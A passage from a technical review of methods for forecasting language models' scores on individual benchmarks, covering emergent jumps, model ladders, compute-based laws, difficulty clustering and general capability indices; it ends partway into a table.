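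Smooth metrics can also look more precise than they are. Madaan and colleagues compared accuracy with the probability of the answer, using the mean score divided by its standard deviation between seeds. By this measure, probability was far better on every task. But the mean includes what a model would get by guessing. Subtracting the chance level first gives a different picture:

| Task | Accuracy: mean / SD | Probability: mean / SD | Accuracy: gain over chance / SD | Probability: gain over chance / SD |
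|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 39 | 662 | 14 | 46 |
| ARC-Challenge | 46 | 382 | 17 | 26 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 199 | 1,641 | 70 | 53 |
| HellaSwag | 608 | 1,921 | 391 | 226 |

Probability still does better on the first two tasks, though by much less, and accuracy does better on the other two. Smoother scores seem to help most on short or difficult tests. *Signal and Noise* found larger benefits for math and code, where small models get almost nothing right but their probabilities still improve. Forecasting methods can use this improvement, but they then have to convert the forecast probability back into accuracy.

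### Jumps that remain under smooth scoring

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) report a case that a change of metric doesn't explain. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mix of English and Chinese text. On 8 of 12 benchmarks, scores improved from the start as loss fell. Scores on the other four (MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K) stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb.

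For MMLU and C-Eval, they repeated the analysis with two smooth measures, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score. The turning point remained. The Brier score improved a little before it, but only towards 0.75, the score a model gets by giving each of four answers a probability of 25%. The models had become less confident in wrong answers without learning which answers were right.

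The remaining irregularity is a bend in the curve, since scores rose gradually after the threshold. That bend is still enough to make a forecast fail, because if every small model has a loss above 2.2, even perfect measurements of their scores would form a flat line. The threshold also depends on the training text and on how the developers divide it into tokens, so another developer can't assume the bend will occur at a loss of 2.2.

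The question format may explain part of the irregularity on MMLU. Madaan and colleagues tested their ten models on the same questions in two ways. After 210 billion tokens of training, the models were still near chance, at 25.9%, when they had to pick a letter from A to D, but scored 37.5% when the researchers compared the probabilities of the answers' full text. The full-text score had risen almost steadily during training. A larger model, with 13 billion parameters, suddenly improved on the letter version at around 800 billion tokens, whether measured by accuracy or by a smooth measure. After that, it did better with letters than with full answers.

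The models had evidently learned some of the material well before they could show it by picking a letter. The late jump reflected a real gain in their ability to answer in this format, but it was a poor guide to when they learned the facts. Du and colleagues doubt that format fully explains the jump, because scores on RACE, a reading test with similar multiple-choice questions, improved from the start. They suspect that MMLU is harder. Both explanations could be true if models first learn to pick letters on questions whose answers are easy to find.

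Zhao and colleagues found that the split between random seeds also appears with smooth scoring. To check that all-or-nothing scoring hadn't produced the successful and unsuccessful clusters in their addition experiment, they also measured the highest loss on any token in each answer, which changes smoothly, and the two clusters remained. The modified Qwen models also still formed clusters on MMLU when the researchers used loss instead of accuracy. A statistical test rejected a distribution with a single peak (p < 0.001). In some cases, loss revealed clusters that accuracy had hidden.

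In a third experiment, small models learned to turn statements such as "My unicorn does move" into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct English rule and a simpler, wrong one, and the test sentences distinguished between them. With three layers, the 80 models formed one cluster around 70% accuracy. With six layers, most scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they consistently applied the wrong rule.

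Better measurement can't make a single run predictable when runs of the same size can either succeed or fail. Suppose half of all runs at some size succeed and score 80%, and the other half fail and score 5%. The average is 42.5%, so a forecast of the average will be off by 37.5 points every time. The useful forecast is a probability of success, but estimating it requires many runs, and developers usually train a large model only once.

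It isn't clear how often this happens in ordinary pretraining. Madaan and colleagues trained ten 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, and the models' scores differed little on any of 13 benchmarks, with an average standard deviation of at most 2.2 points. But the models were still close to chance on the letter version of MMLU, so the comparison doesn't cover the stage of training when a split on that task would be most likely.

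## Can better methods forecast single tasks?

Gadre and colleagues left accurate forecasts of single tasks to future work, and several groups have since attempted them. These groups used more small models, measured something closer to the task than pretraining loss, or treated easy and hard items separately. Their average errors are about 1.5 to 4 percentage points, whereas the earlier forecasts probably missed by tens of points on HellaSwag. But the tests differ a lot in difficulty, and small models already beat chance on most of the tasks.

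### Model ladders

*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) forecasts the scores of two open models from the Allen Institute for AI: OLMo 2 7B, trained on about 4 trillion tokens, and OLMo 2 13B, trained on 5 trillion. The researchers first trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, in four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with 20, 40, 100 or 200 training tokens per parameter. The ladder took less than 1% of the compute of the two large models combined.

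The method predicts in two steps, but it uses a task loss instead of the pretraining loss. For each item, the researchers take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the text of the right answer and divide it by the length of that text. The average over all items is the task loss, L. The first step forecasts L with Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for loss, fitted separately to each task.

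The second step turns the task loss into accuracy with an S-curve:

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀)))

Here a is negative, so accuracy rises as the loss falls. The first step uses only the 16 finished models, but the second can also use checkpoints from the middle of training, which gives about 1,400 data points. This second fit also includes one artificial point, with zero loss and 100% accuracy, to keep the curve sensible on tasks where the small models had barely begun to improve.

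The table shows scores in percent and errors in points. The largest ladder model's scores are approximate because they come from dividing its reported fluctuation in points by the same fluctuation in percent.

| Task | Largest ladder model | 7B forecast | 7B result | 7B error | 13B error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 36 | 48.4 | 49.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA | 77 | 81.2 | 82.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag | 64 | 82.5 | 81.3 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
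| Social IQa | 52 | 58.7 | 59.9 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 64 | 75.7 | 72.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 38 | 44.2 | 49.4 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 70 | 76.6 | 84.6 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 40 | 51.5 | 61.9 | 10.4 | 11.1 |

The forecasts were within about 2 points on the first four tasks but missed by an average of 6.9 points on the other four. The HellaSwag forecast was off by only 1.2 points, even though the 7B model scored about 17 points higher than the largest ladder model. On ARC-Challenge, the gain was about 22 points, but the forecast gain was only about half that.

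Both steps contributed to the miss on ARC-Challenge. For the 7B model, the first step overestimated the task loss by 7%, and the second would have underestimated accuracy by 7.6% even with the true loss. Together they gave a relative error of 16.9%. On Social IQa, the two errors partly cancelled. The forecast loss was 4.3% too high, but the S-curve overestimated accuracy by 4.7% when given the true loss, and the final error was only 2.0%. At least one of the four good forecasts was therefore partly luck.

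Bhagia and colleagues tried to tell in advance which tasks the ladder would get wrong by measuring how much the task loss fluctuated over the last ten checkpoints of the largest ladder model. Across ten tasks, this fluctuation correlated at 0.82 with the error of the second step for the 7B model. The ten include two tasks, BoolQ and WinoGrande (a test of what pronouns refer to), that the researchers left out of their main results because scores on them didn't rise steadily within the ladder. WinoGrande has the largest fluctuation and by far the largest error, 23.7%. Without it, the correlation across the other nine tasks falls to about 0.33.

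They also tried replacing the task loss with loss on general web text from C4. For the 7B model, this cut the relative error on ARC-Challenge from 16.9% to 1.4% but raised it on HellaSwag from 1.4% to 4.5%. The C4 version had lower average error over the eight tasks, at 3.0% against 5.9% for the 7B model and 5.4% against 6.1% for the 13B model. The researchers still preferred the task loss because it worked best for MMLU, the task they cared about most. They knew this only because they already had the large models' scores, which someone forecasting a model that hasn't been trained yet would not have.

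A ladder trained with very little compute isn't enough for an accurate forecast. When the ladder models' combined compute was cut from 3.2% to 0.1% of the 7B model's, the relative error on MMLU rose from 1.3% to about 12%. Adding larger models to the ladder generally helped more than training the small ones for longer.

### From compute straight to accuracy

Researchers at Apple argue that the intermediate loss does more harm than good. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, forecast accuracy from compute in a single step:

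−log Q = A / C^α

Q is the accuracy, corrected for chance on multiple-choice tasks. A and α are fitted separately for each benchmark. The law assumes a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, in this case 20.

The law has only two free parameters, but it produces an S-shaped curve. If each tenfold increase in compute halves −log Q, Q rises to its square root each time. A model that starts at 1% then goes to 10%, 32%, 56%, 75% and 87%, so the gains grow at first and then shrink.

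Krajewski and colleagues fitted the law to models trained with up to 6 × 10^21 operations, then forecast the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The forecasts missed by an average of 2.0 points over 12 benchmarks, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K. In a second comparison in the same paper, the law's average miss was 1.5 points, against 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of two-step prediction. A more flexible formula with six free parameters matched the scores of the models it was fitted to more closely, but its forecasts were slightly worse, missing by 2.0 points on average in that comparison.

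The researchers say two-step prediction is weak because the second step amplifies any error in the first. That explanation fits the ladder's results on ARC-Challenge but not those on Social IQa. When Bhagia and colleagues tested a one-step version of their own method, its average relative error for the 7B model was 6.8%, compared with 5.9% for the two-step version.

The number of free parameters in each formula helps reconcile the two findings. The one-step ladder formula had seven, because it treated model size and data separately, and it was fitted to only 16 models. It also couldn't use the 1,400 checkpoints. The Apple law has two free parameters, and the full study covers 130 training runs. The evidence supports fitting simple formulas to plenty of data more clearly than it supports choosing one-step formulas over two-step ones.

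The simplicity depends on the fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. For other ratios, Krajewski and colleagues use a law with four parameters:

−log Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

They tested it on their largest runs and on all runs with 160 tokens per parameter, and the average miss was 1.8 points.

The training text also limits what the law can forecast. Models trained on C4 alone stayed at chance on math and code, so those tasks had no trend to fit. Even with the better training mix, the researchers dropped every run that scored less than 5 points above chance, because such scores were too noisy. They report that extrapolation becomes reliable only above some level of compute, which differs from task to task.

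### Grouping items by difficulty

Both methods fit one curve to a whole task. Xu, Chen and colleagues argue in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025) that this can't work well when a task mixes easy and hard items. Suppose a model's loss on the right answer is 0.5 nats for one item and 3 nats for another. It then gives the right answers with probabilities of 61% and 5%, an average of 33%. But a formula that starts from the average loss, 1.75 nats, gives e^(−1.75), or 17%. The gap is small if the items in a group have similar losses.

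Their method, Clustering-On-Difficulty, has four steps:

1. Each small model answers every item 100 times. An item's success rates, ordered from the smallest model to the largest, form its difficulty profile.
2. An algorithm groups items with similar profiles, with at least ten items per group. The researchers set aside items that fit no group and items that no small model ever solves.
3. They fit a curve to each group, discard the groups that don't improve clearly with compute, and extrapolate the rest.
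4. They convert the forecast for the remaining items into a forecast for the full test. For this they use a smooth curve that relates the two scores in existing models.

The curve in the third step is

accuracy = g + (1 − g) · exp(−a · C^(−b) − c)

where g is the chance level and c allows for a ceiling below 100%. If both are zero, this is the Apple law.

Xu and colleagues, who work at ByteDance, trained eight models with 122 million to 12 billion parameters and forecast a model with 70 billion. These are the errors in points over eight benchmarks:

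| Method | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| two-step prediction from loss | 5.3 | 9.4 |
| one exponential curve per benchmark | 3.1 | 6.0 |
| Clustering-On-Difficulty | 1.55 | 2.7 |

Part of this accuracy comes from another large model, Alibaba's open Qwen2-72B. The researchers used its scores, along with those of their small models, to fit the conversion curve in the fourth step. Without Qwen2-72B, the average error rises to 2.65 points and the largest to 5.0. Qwen2-72B was also very similar to the target. Both scored 88.6% on GSM8K, and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Qwen2-72B scored 56.9% and the target 57.3%. Copying Qwen2-72B's eight scores as the forecast would have given an average error of 2.6 points, which clustering beats only when Qwen2-72B is included in the fit.

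The choice of clustering algorithm also matters. The paper compares several by their errors on the 70-billion-parameter target itself. The others had average errors of 2.5 to 3.4 points, so some were no more accurate than fitting one exponential curve per benchmark.

Xu and colleagues also tried the method on two less familiar targets. The first was a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its parameters for each token. They reused the groups from their ordinary models and got an average error of 3.1 points, with an error of 8.1 on the programming test MBPP. The second was the 70-billion-parameter model after further training on high-quality text. The average error was 2.2 points, and the largest was 4.8, on the trivia test TriviaQA.

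After the third step, 94% of the items remain for MMLU-Pro and 77% for MATH, but only 53% for BIG-Bench Hard. The forecast for BIG-Bench Hard still missed by only 0.5 points. The method can therefore forecast a test's total score after setting aside nearly half the items, provided that the total can be estimated from the score on the rest. It doesn't forecast results on the items set aside, and Xu and colleagues say that they can't estimate when a larger model will begin to solve an item that no small model has solved.

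### Learning from earlier training runs

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* replaces fixed formulas with NeuNeu, a small neural network that learns from many past training runs how scores tend to develop. Its inputs are the language model's scores on the task so far, the amount of compute between them, and the probability the language model gives to each of 256,000 tokens of held-out text. Ordinary scaling laws use only the average loss on such text, but two models with the same average can be good at predicting quite different tokens.

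The researchers trained NeuNeu on 144 runs from DataDecide, with models of 90 million to 1 billion parameters, 24 training sets and 66 tasks. They gave it the first 20% of each new run and had it forecast the rest. Some of the new runs differed from the original 144 only in their random seed. Others used new training data or came from other developers, and the largest model had 12 billion parameters.

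NeuNeu's predictions were off by 1.99 points on average, compared with 3.56 for logistic laws, which fit an S-curve from loss to accuracy. The table shows the average errors in points for some of the tasks. "Scores only" is a version of NeuNeu that doesn't receive the token probabilities, and "task mean" always predicts the average score from the training runs.

| Task | Task mean | Logistic law | Scores only | NeuNeu |
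|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 6.6 | 4.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| PIQA | 4.6 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 5.3 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| MMLU | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 8.8 | 4.7 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| BoolQ | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.7 | 5.3 |

Compared with always guessing the mean, NeuNeu reduces error by more than 90% on HellaSwag but by only a quarter on BoolQ. Lourie and colleagues found no trend for BoolQ in DataDecide, the source of NeuNeu's training data, so there may have been little for NeuNeu to learn.

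NeuNeu and the logistic laws used different information. The researchers gave the logistic laws the true loss at every later point in the run, which a real forecaster wouldn't know. But those laws didn't use the run's own early scores, and NeuNeu did. According to the paper, a version of NeuNeu given only scores achieves about 90% of the improvement over the logistic laws. Early scores aren't enough on their own, though. An older network that also received them, but had learned from artificial curves, did no better than the logistic laws. NeuNeu's advantage seems to come from combining early scores with training on how language models' scores usually continue. The baselines don't include the simplest forecast from early scores, which assumes that the latest score won't change.

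NeuNeu predicts a range as well as a single number, and 77.6% of the results fell within ranges meant to contain 80%. It can also forecast tasks that were not in its training data. On 13 withheld tasks, its errors were smaller than those of logistic laws fitted to the same tasks.

But the method works only after a fifth of the training run is complete, so a developer who has only small models can't use it to decide whether to start a large run. It can help a developer decide whether to continue a run, and it picked the better of two runs 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for logistic laws.

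### Filling gaps and going beyond the data

Forecasting a result is easier when it falls between known results than when it lies beyond them. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) show how much this matters in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* They collected 56,143 results from BIG-bench, covering 313 tasks and 51 models from six families. They then trained a small neural network to predict each score from the model family, the number of parameters, the task and the number of worked examples in the prompt.

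They first withheld results at random, so the network might have to predict a model's score with two worked examples from its scores with one and three. They then made the test harder. The error in the table is the root-mean-square error in points, which gives extra weight to large misses.

| Withheld results | R² | Error |
|---|---|---|
| random results | 0.95 | 5.0 |
| all results of a model family on a task | 0.89 | 7.4 |
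| all results of several families on several tasks | 0.86 | 8.4 |
| the largest GPT-3 model | 0.70 | 13.1 |
| the largest PaLM model | 0.15 | 27.1 |

In the first three tests, the network's training data included every task and every model family in some other combination. The last two tests require it to extrapolate to a larger model, as a developer would. For PaLM, its predictions were hardly better than using the model's average score as the prediction for every task. The largest PaLM model is nine times the size of the next largest, a smaller step than in the ladder study, but the network had only two smaller PaLM models to learn from.

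Ye and colleagues also examined tasks on which earlier work had reported emergent abilities. When they withheld results at random, the network predicted scores on these tasks almost as well as on the others, with an R² of 0.94. A form of modified arithmetic was among the most predictable tasks, even though scores on it jump abruptly. The researchers suspect that the network had learned about the jump from other models' results, or from the same model's results with a different number of worked examples. The network also sometimes predicted jumps that didn't happen.

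### Where single-task forecasts have worked

The newer methods have similar average errors, but their tests weren't equally hard. The third column compares the target's compute with that of the largest model used in the fit. For NeuNeu, the comparison is with the compute used in the completed part of the run.

| Source | Data from the target's own run | Increase in compute | Average error (points) |
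|---|---|---|---|
| Bhagia and colleagues | none | about 80× and 200× | 3.8 and 4.2 |
| Krajewski and colleagues | none | up to 6.7× | 1.5 or 2.0 |
| Xu and colleagues | none | about 27× | 1.55 |
| *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* | the first 20% | up to 5× | 1.99 |

The ladder has the largest errors but also extrapolates by far the furthest, so the table doesn't show that it is the worst method. On its four best tasks, its predictions were off by only about a point over an 80-fold increase in compute.

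OpenAI extrapolated even further for GPT-4, forecasting its success on HumanEval from models with a thousandth of its compute, according to Krajewski and colleagues. But Xu and colleagues point out that the forecast covered only a subset of the problems.

In the successful forecasts, the small models already scored clearly above chance and usually shared the large model's architecture and training data. The tasks mostly had at least a thousand items, and their scores rose fairly steadily. Errors tended to be larger when one of these conditions was not met, as with the mixture-of-experts model and BoolQ.

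Tasks on which every smaller model scores at chance are the hardest to forecast, and none of these methods has done it from the smaller models' scores alone. Bhagia and colleagues ran into this problem when they switched to a format in which models answer by picking a letter. All 16 ladder models then scored at chance on every task, so the second step had no rise in scores to fit. They had to use checkpoints from the large models themselves, taken after those models' scores had already jumped.

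On every task, the 7B model's scores jumped after about 70,000 training steps and the 13B model's after about 20,000. Because the models differ in size and in tokens per step, both jumps correspond to about 1.2 or 1.3 × 10^22 operations, six or seven times the compute of the largest ladder model. Two models aren't enough to establish a threshold, and a forecaster with only the ladder models would have seen a flat line.

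Forecasting can be easier when a model scores zero on a task than when it scores at chance. If the model has to write out its answer, a developer can run it thousands of times and detect a success rate well below 1%. Xu and colleagues describe an earlier method of this kind, PassUntil, which produced accurate forecasts for models with up to 2.4 billion parameters. They expect it to work better than their own method when the target model is fairly small. Repetition helps much less on a multiple-choice test, because guessing already produces many correct answers.

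*Hinted Scaling Laws*, which gives small models hints, comes closest to solving the problem. But its forecasts still rely on a signal that those models produce only with the hints.

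## How much does a general capability index say about one benchmark?

Most of the methods so far forecast performance on a task from earlier scores on that task. A new benchmark may have few such scores, and a developer may not have run it on the model in question. Scores on other benchmarks can help, because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. When Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models, the median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. A general capability index relies on this agreement to summarize a model's scores in a single number.

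### How an index is built

A plain average of each model's scores wouldn't work, because different models have taken different tests. A weak model tested only on easy benchmarks could get a higher average than a strong model tested only on hard ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solve this by estimating the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. Their formula resembles those used in educational testing:

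score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The curve is S-shaped, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and included only models with at least four scores. They chose the values of C, D and α that minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. When the same models are tested on two benchmarks, their scores show which is harder, and this makes it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common. The formula doesn't use release dates or training compute.

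The predicted score depends only on the difference between C and D, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI's regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The ECI combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

The slope α matters a lot to anyone who wants to turn an index value back into a score. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML, which consists of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles:

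| | WeirdML (α = 0.08) | ARC-AGI (α = 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Going from 145 to 150 on the index adds 10 points on WeirdML but 24 on ARC-AGI.

### How closely scores follow the index

Actual scores scatter around the expected score that the formula gives, and the ECI estimates the amount of scatter separately for each benchmark. On a benchmark where the standard deviation is 10 points for models with an expected score of 50%, it is 6 points for models expected to score 10% or 90%. The ECI treats this scatter as noise, but the scatter includes any real strength or weakness that a model has on that benchmark.

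In Ho and colleagues' data, the formula explains an average of 71% of the variance in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. If the models' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the typical errors are about 8 and 6.5 points, respectively. These percentages somewhat overstate how well the index predicts scores, because the scores being predicted also helped determine the index. The same applies to the correlations Epoch AI reports between the ECI and individual benchmarks, which have a median of 0.90 but go as low as 0.46.

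Some of the larger prediction errors are consistent with models specializing in certain tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability value implied and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which requires understanding images, Gemini models did better than expected and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues therefore caution against using the index to forecast a single benchmark without checking for specialization. They add that extrapolating the benchmark's own scores may be better.

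The index still predicts some other measures better than most single benchmarks do. Ho and colleagues used it to predict models' time horizons, a measure from the research organization METR. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a human. Ho and colleagues fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. The index explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data.

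### Three components instead of one number

An index can keep more information if it has more than one dimension. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on.

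A principal component analysis covered 77 pretrained models from 21 families, using their scores on common benchmarks such as MMLU, HellaSwag, GSM8K and HumanEval. The first component was a weighted average of all the benchmarks and explained nearly 80% of the variance in scores. The second emphasized math and code, and the third mainly programming. Together, the three explained about 97%.

To forecast a further task, Ruan and colleagues fit an S-curve to a model's three component scores, S₁ to S₃:

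score = σ(β₀ + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃)

The weights β differ from task to task, so the third component can have a larger weight for a task that depends heavily on programming, which is not possible with a one-number index.

In their main test, they fitted the curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B (8.4 × 10^22 operations), then predicted the scores of 30 models trained with more. They chose four BIG-bench tasks that earlier work had called emergent, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. The forecasts were accurate, and much better than forecasts from training compute. For the two arithmetic tasks, too many of the 47 models were already nearly perfect, so they made the test harder by cutting the compute limit to a quarter and removing GSM8K from the components. They also published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September on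 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, where the forecasts for the four tasks remained accurate.

The same method predicted GPT-4's performance on two suites of agent tasks, which require a model to take a series of actions. The predictions were based on models that scored more than 10 points lower, and programming ability had a large weight in both. This is a weaker test because the researchers held out only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one suite and only GPT-4 on the other.

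These results go beyond the single-task forecasts in the previous section, where the hardest tasks to forecast were those on which small models scored at chance. This is partly because, with 47 models from many families, some had probably just begun to improve on a task. But Ruan and colleagues also knew the large models' scores on the other benchmarks, which a developer can't know before training a model.

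### A test on economic benchmarks

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how well a set of benchmarks predicts one that is left out. It uses scores for 421 model configurations on twelve benchmarks, which the company Artificial Analysis had published by July 6, 2026. A configuration is a model with a particular reasoning setting, so one model can appear several times. The main analyses use only the 96 configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks.

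Four of the benchmarks are economic, meaning they imitate paid professional work or tasks that require tools. In GDPval, judges compare models' work on professional tasks. Terminal-Bench v2.1 tests command-line work, τ³-Banking covers banking workflows, and τ²-Bench tests tool use in conversations with simulated customers. The other eight cover areas such as science, coding and following instructions.

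Zhu first used factor analysis, which resembles principal component analysis but counts only the variance that benchmarks share. The first of three factors accounted for 74.5% of this shared variance. This factor also correlated with release date, with an R² of 0.505.

Zhu then left out one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. The configurations were in five groups, and each prediction used a formula fitted to the other four groups. The last column of the table converts the errors to points on the assumption that scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. (GDPval has a rating scale instead of a percentage, so the conversion applies only to the other three.)

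| Information used | Variance explained | Error (standard deviations) | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| release timing and model scale | 46% | 0.741 | 11.1 |
| mean of the other benchmarks | 77% | 0.474 | 7.1 |
| three factors | 81% | 0.433 | 6.5 |

The mean of the other benchmarks, a simple general index, explains most of the variation, but an error of 7.1 points is large for many purposes. If the errors are normally distributed, about 95% of scores fall within 14 points of the prediction, and a model predicted to score 65% has roughly a one in four chance of scoring below 60%.

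Using three factors reduced the error by only about 0.6 points. The improvement is statistically reliable with ridge regression, the linear method behind the last two rows of the table, and another linear method gave almost the same gain. But with two methods based on decision trees, the three factors did much worse than the mean. With one of these, a random forest, the error rose from 0.49 to roughly 0.7 standard deviations. The tree-based methods were less accurate to begin with, and 96 configurations may be too few for them to use three inputs well. These results are some evidence that a single number leaves out useful information, but the benefit of using three factors is small and depends on the method.

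The first factor alone explained only 11% of the variance, far less than the plain mean did, which seems to contradict the findings above. This is probably because Zhu calculated the factor scores for the prediction test in a way that largely removes from each factor what it shares with the other two. The first factor therefore loses most of the general ability that makes the mean a good predictor.

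The test was also fairly easy in one respect, because Zhu predicted some benchmarks partly from similar ones. He used Terminal-Bench Hard in predicting Terminal-Bench v2.1, and τ³-Banking in predicting τ²-Bench. Zhu acknowledges that leaving out all four economic benchmarks at once would have been a stricter test, but he didn't run it. Errors could well be larger for a benchmark that isn't similar to any other in the index.

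Estimates of a model's general capabilities improve predictions much more for some benchmarks than for others. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) studied 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. For each task, he estimated five capabilities from the other 18 tasks, fitted their relationship to the task on the lowest-scoring 80% of models, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was about two thirds lower than when predicting from model size alone. The reduction was 93% for Penguins in a Table, which asks for facts from a small table, but only 16% for Object Counting. Penguins in a Table is very similar to one of the other tasks, Reasoning about Colored Objects, and scores on the two have a rank correlation of 0.93.

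### Why models released together are harder to tell apart

Newer models tend to be better at almost everything, so a 2026 model will outscore a 2023 one on almost any benchmark. This raises the correlation between two benchmarks even if they rank models released in the same month differently. Epoch AI gives this as a reason to expect higher correlations for benchmarks whose results span many years.

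A simple calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that release date explains a share d of the variance on each of two benchmarks, and that r₀ is the correlation between them among models of the same age. The correlation across all models is then

r = d + (1 − d) · r₀

In Zhu's data, the average rank correlation between benchmarks is 0.79. If date explains half the variance in each benchmark, as it does for the first factor, the correlation among models of the same age (r₀) is (0.79 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.58. One benchmark therefore explains about 62% of the variance in another across all models (0.79²), but only about 34% among models of the same age (0.58²). The 34% is a rough estimate, since date doesn't explain exactly half the variance on every benchmark.

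Zhu adjusted for release date by fitting a line from date to each benchmark's scores and repeating the factor analysis on the differences from that line. The first factor's share of common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This drop of 14.9 points is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −5.3 to 32.7. With only one configuration per model, the drop was 24.1 points. Later models are better partly because of better data and training, so the adjustment also removes real progress. It is useful for comparing models of the same age, but it doesn't show that the general factor isn't real.

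Kearns made a similar adjustment for model size instead of date. The average rank correlation between the 19 tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so about three quarters of the correlation remained. His thesis also reports that the first factor explained 72% of common variance in one analysis and 41% in another. The size adjustment didn't cause this difference, because the share was 41% with or without it once he had converted the scores to a logistic scale, which stretches out differences near the top and bottom.

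General ability therefore still matters among models of similar age and size. The difficulty is that these models differ less, while the prediction errors stay about as large. Suppose the errors for two models are independent, with a standard deviation of 7.1 points each, so that the error in the difference between them is about 10 points:

| Predicted scores | Chance that the model with the higher prediction really scores higher |
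|---|---|
| 60% and 20% | practically 100% |
| 60% and 50% | 84% |
| 60% and 57% | 62% |

*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) found the same problem in leading models. It compared the scores of 34 models from ten developers on SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The correlation was 0.72, but predictions of GPQA scores from SWE-bench scores were typically off by 8.2 points, with a 95% range of 16.2 points either way. The five best models on SWE-bench were within 1.3 points of each other on that benchmark. The fitted line predicts that their GPQA scores would differ by only 0.7 points, but they differed by up to 9.1.

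Many of these errors depend on the developer. When Amin predicted the GPQA scores of one developer's models from a line fitted to all the others, the average miss ranged from 6.5 points for OpenAI to 12.4 for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares Claude models' general ECI with versions of the index that use only benchmarks from one field. Across most generations, the models did better on software engineering than their general ECI implied. They did worse on math, though Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one ECI point of their general score.

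According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, a model with a math ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well on math benchmarks as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, a gap of 5 ECI points can change the expected score by about 25 points. If the gap persists across a developer's models, a forecaster can add the developer's usual deviation to the prediction.

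### Existing models and future models

If an existing model is missing a score, its index value can be calculated from tests it has already taken and used to estimate that score. Zhu's test resembles this situation because each group of held-out models overlapped in age with the models used to fit the formula. Ruan and colleagues' test is harder because the held-out models were stronger than those used in the fit, but the researchers still had the held-out models' other scores.

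A model that doesn't exist yet has no scores, so a forecaster has to predict its index value first. One way is to use training compute. Ruan and colleagues found that within a model family, the first component rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute (R² above 0.9). Ho and colleagues extrapolated over time instead. On their original scale, the capability of the leading models rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Three more years at that pace would add between 1.35 and 2.0 units, compared with a gap of about 1.05 between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

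An error in the forecast index is a shared error, while a model's particular strengths and weaknesses are task-specific deviations. For a score near 50%, one ECI point changes the expected score by about α/4. If the two kinds of error are independent, the total variance is approximately

(α/4)² · (variance of the index forecast) + (variance of the task-specific deviation)

Suppose the task-specific deviation has a standard deviation of 7 points, and that forecasts of the index are typically off by 3 ECI points:

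| Benchmark | Change per ECI point | Typical error, existing model | Typical error, future model |
|---|---|---|---|
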